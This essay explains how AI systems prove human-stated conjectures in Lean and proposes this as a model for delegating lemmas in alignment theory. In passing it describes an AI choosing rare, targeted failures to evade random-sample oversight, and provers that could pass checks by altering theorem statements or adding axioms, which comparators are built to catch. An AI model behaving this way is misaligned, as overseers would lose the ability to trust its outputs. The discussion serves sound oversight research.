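# AI proofs of human-stated conjectures as a model for delegating lemmas in AI alignment theory

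## What does it mean for a human to state a theorem and an AI to prove it?

A theorem consists of a statement and a proof. The statement is a claim, for example that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is a chain of reasoning that leads to the claim from starting points that mathematicians accept. A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved.

For most of the history of mathematics, people supplied both the statements and the proofs. Computers began to help in the 1950s, and in 1956 the Logic Theorist program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the four color theorem to a finite list of cases and had a machine work through them. Large language models changed the division of labor, and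 by 2026 it was common for a person to write a statement, an AI system to look for a proof, and a small program to check it. In the most famous case, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and he found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Alpöge released about 17 million lines of machine-checkable code and a short explanatory note, but no conventional paper.

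### Six steps, and who takes them

Proving is only one part of mathematical work. Liu divides research into discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, a test of AI systems on questions from mathematicians' unpublished work, use a coarser division: choosing questions, building definitions and theories, and proving answers. Neither scheme separates the exact wording of a claim from the choice of question or theory behind it. Delegation depends on that separation, so a different cut is more useful:

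| Step | What happens | Who does it when a human delegates the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Someone decides which claim would be worth having | Human |
| Fix the definitions | Every term gets an exact meaning | Human |
| State the claim | Someone writes the claim as one exact sentence | Human |
| Prove it | Someone finds reasoning that establishes the claim | AI |
| Check it | Someone or something confirms that each step follows | A small program |
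| Explain and use it | People work out why the claim is true and build on it | Human, often with AI help |

A lemma is a proved statement meant to help prove or support something larger. A delegated lemma is one that a human states and an AI proves. The statement has to include everything the human wants, because the AI's only task is to prove it.

When a human states a theorem and an AI proves it, the human still does most of the work that matters, according to the mathematicians who ran *First Proof*. They took most of their ten questions from lemmas in larger works and reported that identifying those lemmas as the crucial steps took significant effort. Their historical example is the Poincaré conjecture. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics that describes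 how such objects change. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which reports the follow-up test, calls discovering good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving. This is the judgment of practitioners rather than a measured result, and they say they know of no concrete experiment that would test an AI's ability to produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

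### Statements that a machine can read

Mathematicians normally state theorems informally, in ordinary mathematical language, and rely on readers to fill in the conventions. Fermat's Last Theorem is usually stated as "when n is 3 or more, no whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ", and mathematicians understand that zero does not count. A formal statement makes the same claim in a language that a computer can process, so it must exclude zero explicitly. Kevin Buzzard gives this example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. The natural numbers in Lean, one such language, include 0, so a careless formal version of Fermat's theorem is false because a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation. Specialists call a formal statement that differs from what its author meant a misformalization.

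People or AI systems write formal statements and proofs as code in a proof assistant, software that checks them step by step. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. One big reason is Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, which human experts review. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts it at over two million lines, covering most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems. The definitions matter more than the theorems to someone who wants to delegate a lemma, because if Mathlib already has the right notion of a prime number or a probability measure, the human can state a claim about it in a few lines without first defining it.

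The smallest possible example comes from Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first word announces a theorem and the second is its name. The statement, 2 = 2, is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof belongs after `by`, but here there is only `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal, even a false one such as 2 = 3. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that a thing equals itself, completes the proof. If the statement were 2 = 3, `rfl` would fail.

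Internally, `sorry` is an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. The first treats two claims that imply each other as equal, the second allows one to pick an element from any collection that has one, and the third allows one to merge objects that count as equivalent. A user can add others, even false ones. Abramov adds the axiom 2 = 3 and then proves that 2 + 2 = 6. Lean replaces each 2 with a 3, and `rfl` proves the resulting goal, 3 + 3 = 6. Since 2 + 2 ≠ 6 is also provable, the system now contains a contradiction, from which every statement follows. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, including those that come in through other theorems. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains how to read the list. If it contains only the three standard axioms, the proof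 uses no added axioms and has no unfinished parts. An entry named `sorryAx` means that the proof, or a result it depends on, is unfinished.

That makes `sorry` a good tool for delegating work. A mathematician can state a large theorem and the lemmas it needs, leave every lemma as `sorry`, and prove the large theorem from them. Lean then confirms that the lemmas would be enough, before anyone has proved them. It does not confirm that they are true, so a false lemma can go unnoticed until somebody tries to prove it. People divided work this way before AI systems could do it well. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a project on the prime number theorem, which quantifies how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich drew up a "blueprint", a map of all the statements and their dependencies, and volunteers with a few free hours at the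 weekend each took a piece. De Moura compares the mathematician in such a project to a program manager who sets the architecture while people all over the world fill in the proofs. An AI prover can take the place of the volunteers.

### Why the prover need not be trustworthy

Kontorovich did not need to vet the volunteers because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose that each point in an argument offers ten plausible moves and the shortest proof takes fifty. There are then 10⁵⁰ sequences of that length to consider, but a program can check any one of them by examining fifty moves. Real provers, human or AI, do far better than blind search, but they all face a theoretical limit. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether a proof exists, though a program can always check a given proof.

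In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects finished proofs. Users write short commands like `rfl`, which Lean expands into a long, completely explicit proof in a minimal language, and the kernel checks only that proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this design is meant to make the system more trustworthy. The tools that help people and AI systems write proofs can be large, complicated and buggy, because the kernel still has to accept any proof they produce.

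Checking is also fast. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* times different kernels on the whole of Mathlib, an export of 5.9 gigabytes. Lean's official kernel takes 33.7 minutes and the fastest alternative takes 63 seconds. Proofs in ordinary prose take much more work to check. For its second batch, *First Proof* recruited thirty expert referees to judge thirty-nine AI solutions, with at least two reports on each. The referees repeatedly found that solutions handled the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". That is the worst place for a gap, because a tired reader will miss it. In Lean, a skipped step leaves the proof incomplete.

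Mechanical checking can still require a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If an AI returns a proof and the kernel accepts it, the human learns that the formal statement holds, but if the AI returns nothing, the human cannot tell whether the statement is false, unprovable from the axioms, or just hard to prove.

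Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. The current Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the category of "malicious" code, meaning code that goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. According to the reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. So the human still has to trust the logic, the kernel and the tools around it, and read the statement carefully.

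That reading need not be burdensome. Taylor, who had little programming experience, could confidently check that AI systems had formalized his research papers correctly after roughly ten hours of Lean classes. He distinguishes autoformalization, in which an AI writes the formal code with little human input, from a halfway version in which a human guides the definitions and statements. Delegating a lemma is close to the halfway version. Taylor is one enthusiast who had expert collaborators in his own field, so ten hours is probably near the low end.

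A kernel's check of a proof does not show whether the lemma was worth proving. Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### What alignment theory is

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Most of it consists of experiments on models, but alignment theory uses definitions and theorems. Much of the theory concerns overseers that are weaker than the systems they oversee. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks under what conditions oversight schemes lead to good outcomes, when they provably cannot work, and how large their errors can get. One of its framings is a game between a trusted verifier with limited computing power and a stronger, untrusted prover. Lean's kernel and an AI prover have this same relationship. But alignment theorists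 also want methods for questions that nobody can state formally, where the verifier may be a person with fallible judgment.

A simple claim about oversight can be stated as a theorem. An AI answers a large number of questions, and at least a fraction ε of the answers are bad. A supervisor draws k answers at random, each draw independent of the others and of which answers are bad, and always recognizes a bad answer. Then the chance that the supervisor finds no bad answers is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. If one answer in a hundred is bad and the supervisor reads 300, that chance is below 5 percent.

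The proof takes one line, and any current AI could write it in Lean. The human still has to decide what counts as "bad", because the theorem holds for any definition, and to judge whether the AI can predict which answers the supervisor will read, because the theorem assumes it cannot. The theorem also offers almost no assurance against an AI that spoils one answer in a million, chosen because that one matters. Three hundred random draws would miss it more than 99.9 percent of the time. The alignment team at the UK AISI raises this last concern about its own field. Theorems about learning typically guarantee success in all but a small fraction of cases and treat the failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might choose where to fail.

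Such a result is useful as a lemma in a larger argument that some system is safe. The same team sketches an argument of this kind for debate, a scheme in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge. A developer would have to defend four claims: that training taught the AIs to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers when they play it well, that their behavior stays similar once the system is in use, and that being correct most of the time is enough for safety. The second claim is the best suited to a theorem. The first and third depend on what happens inside neural networks, and the team expects to need experiments as well as proofs. The fourth depends on what people will use the system for.

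Mathematicians who delegate a lemma usually start from definitions that earlier generations argued over and settled. Alignment theorists often lack such definitions. For example, the AISI agenda still lists finding a useful formal definition of honesty as an open problem. But the UK AISI team thinks there are already enough well-defined problems to occupy ten times as many theorists, and that most can be worked on separately. If the team is right, AI systems, which can now produce proofs in quantity, could advance a good deal of alignment theory. If the hard part is deciding what to prove, they will help much less.

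## How does an AI find a proof that a computer can check?

Lean users usually write proofs with commands known as tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the proof state: the assumptions available at that point and the goals that remain. This short proof establishes that the square of an even number is even:

```
theorem square_of_even (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n ^ 2) := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
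  exact ⟨2 * k ^ 2, by ring⟩
```

At first the only assumption is that n is even, and the goal is to prove that n² is even. Mathlib defines an even number as some number plus itself, so the first tactic picks a k with n = k + k and replaces n with k + k everywhere. The goal is now to prove that (k + k)² is even. The second tactic supplies 2k² as the number that gives (k + k)² when doubled, and `ring`, a tactic for routine algebra, confirms the equation. If the proof used 3k² instead, Lean would report an error on that line.

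AI provers depend on this immediate feedback. Some choose one tactic at a time and look at the new state before choosing the next. Others write a whole draft, run it through Lean and fix whatever Lean rejects. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, works one tactic at a time, while the general language models that have mostly replaced it write whole drafts.

### AlphaProof: searching tactic by tactic

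AlphaProof's designers first had to find enough practice material, because people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in English. The dataset behind *NanoProof* (2026), a small open prover, contains 92,927 proofs from Mathlib, which is very few for training a language model. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate about one million problems written in ordinary language into Lean. The translator produced many versions of each problem, for a total of 80 million formal statements according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026).

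Many of those translations were presumably wrong, but that does little harm in training. A mistranslated problem is still an exact claim, and AlphaProof can practice on it by proving or disproving it. The same mistake in a delegated lemma would make the proof useless, because the human wants that particular claim proved.

The proof-search network has 3 billion parameters. It trained first on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of general data, then on 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics, and then on the translated problems. Given a proof state, it suggests tactics and estimates how promising the state is.

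To prove a theorem, AlphaProof builds a tree of states with the statement as its root. The network suggests several tactics, Lean runs them, and each one that works leads to a new state. The search concentrates on the branches that the network rates highly and returns to others when it gets stuck. Once a state has no goals left, the tactics leading to it form a proof. AlphaProof also looks for disproofs, so it can settle false statements too. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the design to an earlier program, Hypertree Proof Search, to which AlphaProof added an evaluation network in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

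The network then improves by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Each proof that Lean accepts counts as a success, and DeepMind used these successes to strengthen the network so that it could solve harder problems in the next round. The training covered millions of problems and ran for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics competition for high-school students.

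DeepMind kept training AlphaProof during the contest, using a method called test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof generated variations of each problem it could not yet solve, tried to prove them, and learned from the ones it solved until it could solve the original.

People translated the six Olympiad problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

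Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, put training at tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips) and test-time learning at several TPU-days per problem. *NanoProof* got weaker results with less than one ten-thousandth as much computing. Given sixteen attempts per problem, it solved 50.8 percent of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in Lean. Newer agents have effectively solved that benchmark, so *NanoProof* is mainly valuable because it lets a university group study the method.

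Chen and Jiang also point out that Mathlib already has nearly all the concepts needed for Olympiad problems. The exception was plane geometry, where its coverage was too thin, so DeepMind had to build another system. A researcher whose lemma concerns a concept missing from Mathlib faces the same problem.

### Drafting, running Lean and repairing

A language model can also write a complete proof in one pass. This is fast, but the model never sees the intermediate states, so a small early mistake can invalidate the later steps and cause Lean to reject the whole proof. To correct such mistakes, the model can work as a human programmer does, running Lean on a draft, reading the error messages, changing the faulty lines and running Lean again. Where it cannot yet prove a step, it can write the placeholder `sorry` and come back later.

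An AI does not have to be designed for mathematics to find proofs that a computer can check. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from the software verification company Galois, reports that Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, was surprisingly good at proving theorems. It completed many complex proof steps independently but still needed a human "project manager". Numina-Lean-Agent later gave Claude Code a few extra tools, including a search engine for Mathlib's theorems. Search matters because a prover that cannot find the theorem it needs among hundreds of thousands has to prove it again. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent and AxiomProver each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, while Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, solved 11.

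By September 2026, people no longer needed to write Lean or Python code themselves, according to a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

### AlphaProof Nexus and the open problems

Competition problems have known answers. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the draft-and-repair method also works on open problems, where nobody knows the answer, by running a system called AlphaProof Nexus on hundreds of them. The Google DeepMind team built several versions of the system, and the simplest is little more than the loop above.

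In this basic agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately on the same Lean file, which contains the statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof. Each copy edits the file, and Lean compiles it after every edit and returns any errors. At the end of a session, a comparator called SafeVerify checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the model has not added axioms. Without a comparator, a model could pass by changing the theorem. If the file fails this check, the copy restores the previous version. If the proof still has gaps, the copy leaves notes in the file for the next session. When one copy finishes a proof, the others stop.

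The full version adds AlphaProof and a shared pool of unfinished drafts. The language model can call AlphaProof on small goals inside a draft, and AlphaProof returns true, false or unresolved. If the result is false, the model can drop that step from its plan early. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeatedly ranks seven drafts at a time, and these rankings are used to give every draft a rating like a chess player's. The system works more on highly rated drafts but also gives newer and less explored ones a chance. The ranking model is instructed to accept gaps in routine steps but to penalize a draft that leaves its central idea unproved, the same fault the *First Proof* referees complained about in proofs written in prose.

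Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on all 353 problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that volunteers had stated in Lean by early February 2026, out of more than 1,200 on the website that catalogs them. It solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalog of number sequences. The team then went back to the nine Erdős problems with simpler systems:

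| System | Result on the nine Erdős problems |
|---|---|
| Full version | Solved all nine; two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two hard ones |
| Basic agent | Solved all nine; about twice as cost-efficient as the full version on most |
| Basic agent with smaller Gemini models | Solved none |
| AlphaProof alone, without test-time learning | Solved none |

The comparison is a little unfair to the basic agent, because the team tested it only on problems that the full version had already solved, and it might have solved others. Still, the results suggest that the language model mattered more than the rest of the system. This surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues, who had chosen the elaborate design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the work. They expect the design's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

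One of the nine, posed by Erdős and András Sárközy in 1970, is to find an infinite set of whole numbers in which no member a divides the sum of two larger members b and c, and which has at least some constant times √N members up to N for every large N. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks of numbers. Each block has its own odd prime p. Every number in the block is a multiple of p, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. If a is in the block and b or c is in a later one, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2, so it is not a multiple of p and a cannot divide it. If all three are in the same block, they lie within 10 percent of one another, so b + c could only be 2a. To rule that out, the agent used a trick with binary and ternary digits to choose the numbers in each block so that none lies exactly halfway between two others.

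The trick is unnecessary. Both b and c are larger than a, so their sum is larger than 2a. It is also smaller than 3a, so a cannot divide it. The agent settled a question that had been open for more than fifty years, but Tsoukalas and colleagues add that, after they shared the proof, it turned out that a minor change to a construction in the 1970 paper would also have answered it.

Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the failed attempts. If each of the other 344 attempts also cost $300, the nine proofs cost about $106,000 in total, or nearly $12,000 each. The true figure may be higher, because an agent that finds no proof keeps going until its budget runs out. For someone who needs one particular lemma, the solve rate matters more than the price, and here it was 2.5 percent. The rate could be higher for lemmas, since many are open only because nobody has tried to prove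 them, whereas people have tried and failed to solve the Erdős problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also no longer among the strongest models.

The successes were in fields such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is mature and problems often break into manageable pieces. Some failed attempts were also useful, because each left a file in which Lean had checked everything except the marked gaps, so the mathematicians who worked with the team could concentrate on those gaps.

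The agents were also good at exposing faulty formal statements. A prover searching for any valid proof will exploit an error in the statement if that gives the shortest one. When a few lines of Lean settle a famous problem, the most likely explanation is an error in the formal statement, such as forgetting to exclude zero. This only catches errors that make a statement easy to prove or disprove. The OEIS results need particular care because a Gemini-based agent wrote the formal statements. Gemini had also picked the conjectures from a list of 2,649, on instructions to choose interesting ones that were not famous. So these were not quite delegated lemmas, since people had written the conjectures in ordinary language but an AI chose among them and fixed their exact form.

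### Formalizing a proof that people already have

Unlike in the Erdős work, where the AI had to discover an argument, autoformalization of a known proof starts from one that people have already found and checked. The AI has to translate it and fill in everything the written proof leaves out. The largest example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. Anthropic published a complete Lean version in September 2026, after a run that began on 7 August and took 11 days. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard had been working on a formalization since 2024 and expected it to take years.

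Dozens of Claude agents did the work, using a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and produced about six billion tokens of output. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally set priorities, such as asking for a major supporting theorem to be finished soon. The agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, and adapted 106 files from earlier formalization projects. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

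The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me. This platform keeps all the statements in one shared tree with Lean proofs as the links, according to DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University. Agents could see from the tree which statements were still open and which results depended on them. Each statement also had a plain English description so that agents could find and reuse it. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation.

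Before an agent worked on a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. The agents also checked one another's plans. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma another had listed as a few days' work required a deep theorem by Ken Ribet, which had been estimated to take months. The agents' estimates were often far too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished that evening.

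No human had to approve those 29,511 intermediate statements. If an agent had stated a lemma wrongly, either its proof would have failed or the lemma would not have fit where the next proof needed it. A human needs to read only the final theorem, and a comparator confirmed that it matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which uses only basic arithmetic. An alignment theorist could leave all the intermediate steps of a long argument to an AI, as long as the final theorem and the definitions in it are right. Accepting one of the AI's intermediate lemmas as a result in its own right would be riskier.

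A known proof makes success far more predictable. The Erdős agents failed 344 times out of 353, while Anthropic's agents, once they had a good way of organizing the work, finished formalizing Wiles's argument, one of the longest in number theory, at the first serious try. The models and budgets differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap makes sense because Wiles had already found the ideas and the remaining difficulty was mostly scale. Smaller projects need far fewer resources. In a side experiment, Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

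AI systems often both find an argument and formalize it. In much of the AI work on Erdős problems in late 2025 and early 2026, a language model suggested an argument in ordinary language, and then a system such as Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude now often formalizes while it is still looking for a proof and uses the finished pieces to test its ideas, much as it would run a numerical simulation. The company contrasts the Fermat run with the AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, where the mathematics itself was new.

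### Proof checking as a training signal

Lean's output is an unusually good training signal because no person has to grade the answers. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, which can reward answers that merely look right. Lean rejects a plausible argument with a gap in it. It can also check proofs without being better at mathematics than the model, so the signal stays reliable as the problems get harder. DeepMind could train on millions of statements without knowing in advance which were true. The signal can still go wrong if the prover can alter the statement, add axioms or exploit a bug in the checker, which is why AlphaProof Nexus tests every finished file.

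Reliable checking also makes a low success rate tolerable. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of proving a lemma, 300 independent attempts will produce at least one proof more than 95 percent of the time, and Lean can identify it with little computation. With prose proofs, someone would have to read hundreds of wrong arguments to find the right one. Real attempts are not fully independent, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Tsoukalas and colleagues found that extra attempts brought diminishing returns.

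The main weakness of the signal is that it is all or nothing. The checker rejects a proof that lacks one step just as it rejects nonsense, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof's easier variants and the ranking model in AlphaProof Nexus were two ways around this. The ranking model can misjudge which drafts are promising, but it only decides where the effort goes, so its mistakes waste money without letting a false theorem through.

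Lean also accepts correct proofs whether or not they are short or illuminating. It accepted the Erdős proof even though it includes an unnecessary trick. Most of the Fermat code is machine-written, and Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Developers could reward shorter proofs by counting lines, but clarity is harder to measure.

Rewarding a good choice of statement is harder still. Chen and Jiang do not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce new concepts, because a model cannot easily tell whether an idea is new to mathematics or only new to itself. The value of an idea may also take decades to appear, which is too late to reward a model during training. Einstein, for example, needed Bernhard Riemann's way of measuring distance on curved spaces for general relativity decades after Riemann developed it.

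## What happened when humans supplied the statements and AI the proofs?

During 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of questions that people had already written down, from small lemmas in unpublished papers to the Riemann hypothesis. The famous successes are a poor guide to how well AI would do if someone else gave it a lemma. Judging that requires knowing how people chose the statements, how much they helped the AI and how often it failed, and companies publish much less about the failures.

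### First Proof

The test closest to delegating lemmas was *First Proof*. On 5 February eleven mathematicians, including Abouzaid, released ten questions from their own research, with the answers encrypted, and gave the public about a week to try AI systems on them. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, likens the questions to the small problems that a mathematician might give a talented graduate student. Human mathematical help was prohibited, but the organizers did not enforce this rule.

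The organizers had also tested AI models on the questions. The models wrote a confident-sounding proof for every question, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. An almost identical proof for question 9 turned out to already exist. An archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of his proof for question 1, but the models still could not fill in the gaps.

OpenAI did better with an internal model that was still in training. The model solved questions 9 and 10 early on and, by the company's estimate, at least three more over the following days as training continued. On 14 February Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company stopped claiming question 2 and said that at least five proofs were probably right, with several others still under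 review.

OpenAI's employees sometimes told the model to retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after outside experts had commented, and for some questions chose the best of a few attempts. A score of five out of ten does not reflect the work of choosing.

In June the organizers ran a second batch of ten problems themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university teams' programs, which call publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. The contributors had discarded two candidate problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. They had also tried the rest on several strong models for up to half an hour each, and none was solved.

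At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, meaning its proof was essentially flawless or had small errors that an expert could easily fix. On two others, the best attempt needed serious repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last, Larry Guth's problem about how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas.

As a postdoc, Guth spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on that proof. By contrast, a problem about a heat equation with random noise took three experts four to five weeks, yet one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. So the time a person needs to prove a lemma does not reliably predict whether an AI can prove it.

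Closeness to published work was a better guide. Richard Schwartz had proved that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For *First Proof* he wrote a variant to which his published theorem does not directly apply. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and several solutions copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him. Copying without citation would be plagiarism in a human author, but the systems' ability to adapt a known argument to slightly different assumptions is useful, because many supporting lemmas need this kind of adaptation.

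### A conjecture that turned out to be false

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of dots that can be exactly one inch apart when n dots are drawn on a sheet of paper. Nine dots spaced one inch apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that for large n, a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more pairs than a one-inch grid. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

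On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. A reader in tedsanders's thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* quotes the company's exact result: for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n dots has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that does not depend on n. The original proof does not give a value for δ.

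Humans contributed little to the search. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that an OpenAI team gave the conjecture to an internal model trained for general reasoning and asked whether Erdős was right. The model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. It built a highly symmetric lattice of points in a higher-dimensional space and found a way to flatten it onto the plane. OpenAI later said it had discovered the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, which suggests that the conjecture was one problem among several.

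Most experts had believed Erdős, so they had spent more effort trying to prove him right than looking for a counterexample. The tools the model used already existed. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the experts who assembled to check the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the AI got lucky in finding a case that experts had missed, but he guessed that such cases would not be rare, and results from the rest of the year supported his guess.

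Several of these experts would have preferred a proof, because it would probably have needed new ideas that apply elsewhere. But the disproof was also useful. Will Sawin soon improved on the AI's arrangement, and he and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove another old conjecture, that any set of real numbers has either many different sums or many different products. Someone who delegates a lemma should therefore ask the AI to prove or disprove it. If the lemma is false, the larger argument needs repair, and the counterexample may show which assumption is missing.

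The unit distance problem was also ready to hand over to an AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of them. Erdős had scattered them over more than 1,000 papers and stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. By the time AI companies turned to the problems, he had done much of the human part of delegation for more than a thousand of them.

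Even this list had errors. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had used GPT-5.2 to solve Problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. An old proof is as good as a new one for a researcher who only needs the lemma to be true, and an AI can help by searching the literature. But an old proof is much weaker evidence of what AI can prove.

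### Ten results, then hundreds

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its model Astra. Each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them a selection. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that, for certain groups, an algebraic object built from the group determines it completely. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

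OpenAI wrote that the total number of tokens needed for these problems would cost roughly $2,000, which most naturally means $200 per problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, understood it as less than $2,000 for each. Either way, the figure covers only the solved problems, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many others it had tried and failed to solve.

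Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, and that it had not spent a lot on any of them (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A post by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passes on a rumor that OpenAI tried around 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2 percent. This is hearsay, but the rate is close to the 2.5 percent that Google DeepMind reported for Erdős problems.

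One of the ten concerned quantum parallel repetition. Two players who share entangled particles but can't communicate play many copies of a game at once. If they can't always win a single copy, their chance of winning every copy shrinks as the number of copies grows, and the problem is to determine how quickly. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes spending a couple of years on this as a graduate student. In 2016 he proved that the chance falls at least polynomially. The AI started from where his paper had stopped and proved that the chance falls exponentially. Only a month earlier, Yuen had tried the earlier model GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it had made little progress.

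Newer models that were already public could do more. Within 24 hours of the announcement, Levent Alpöge had used Claude Fable to obtain five of the ten results, with a generic prompt and no internet access. This makes Astra look less exceptional, but Alpöge had the advantage of knowing that an AI had just solved all ten problems. His success rate of one half is therefore weak evidence of how Claude would do on problems nobody had screened.

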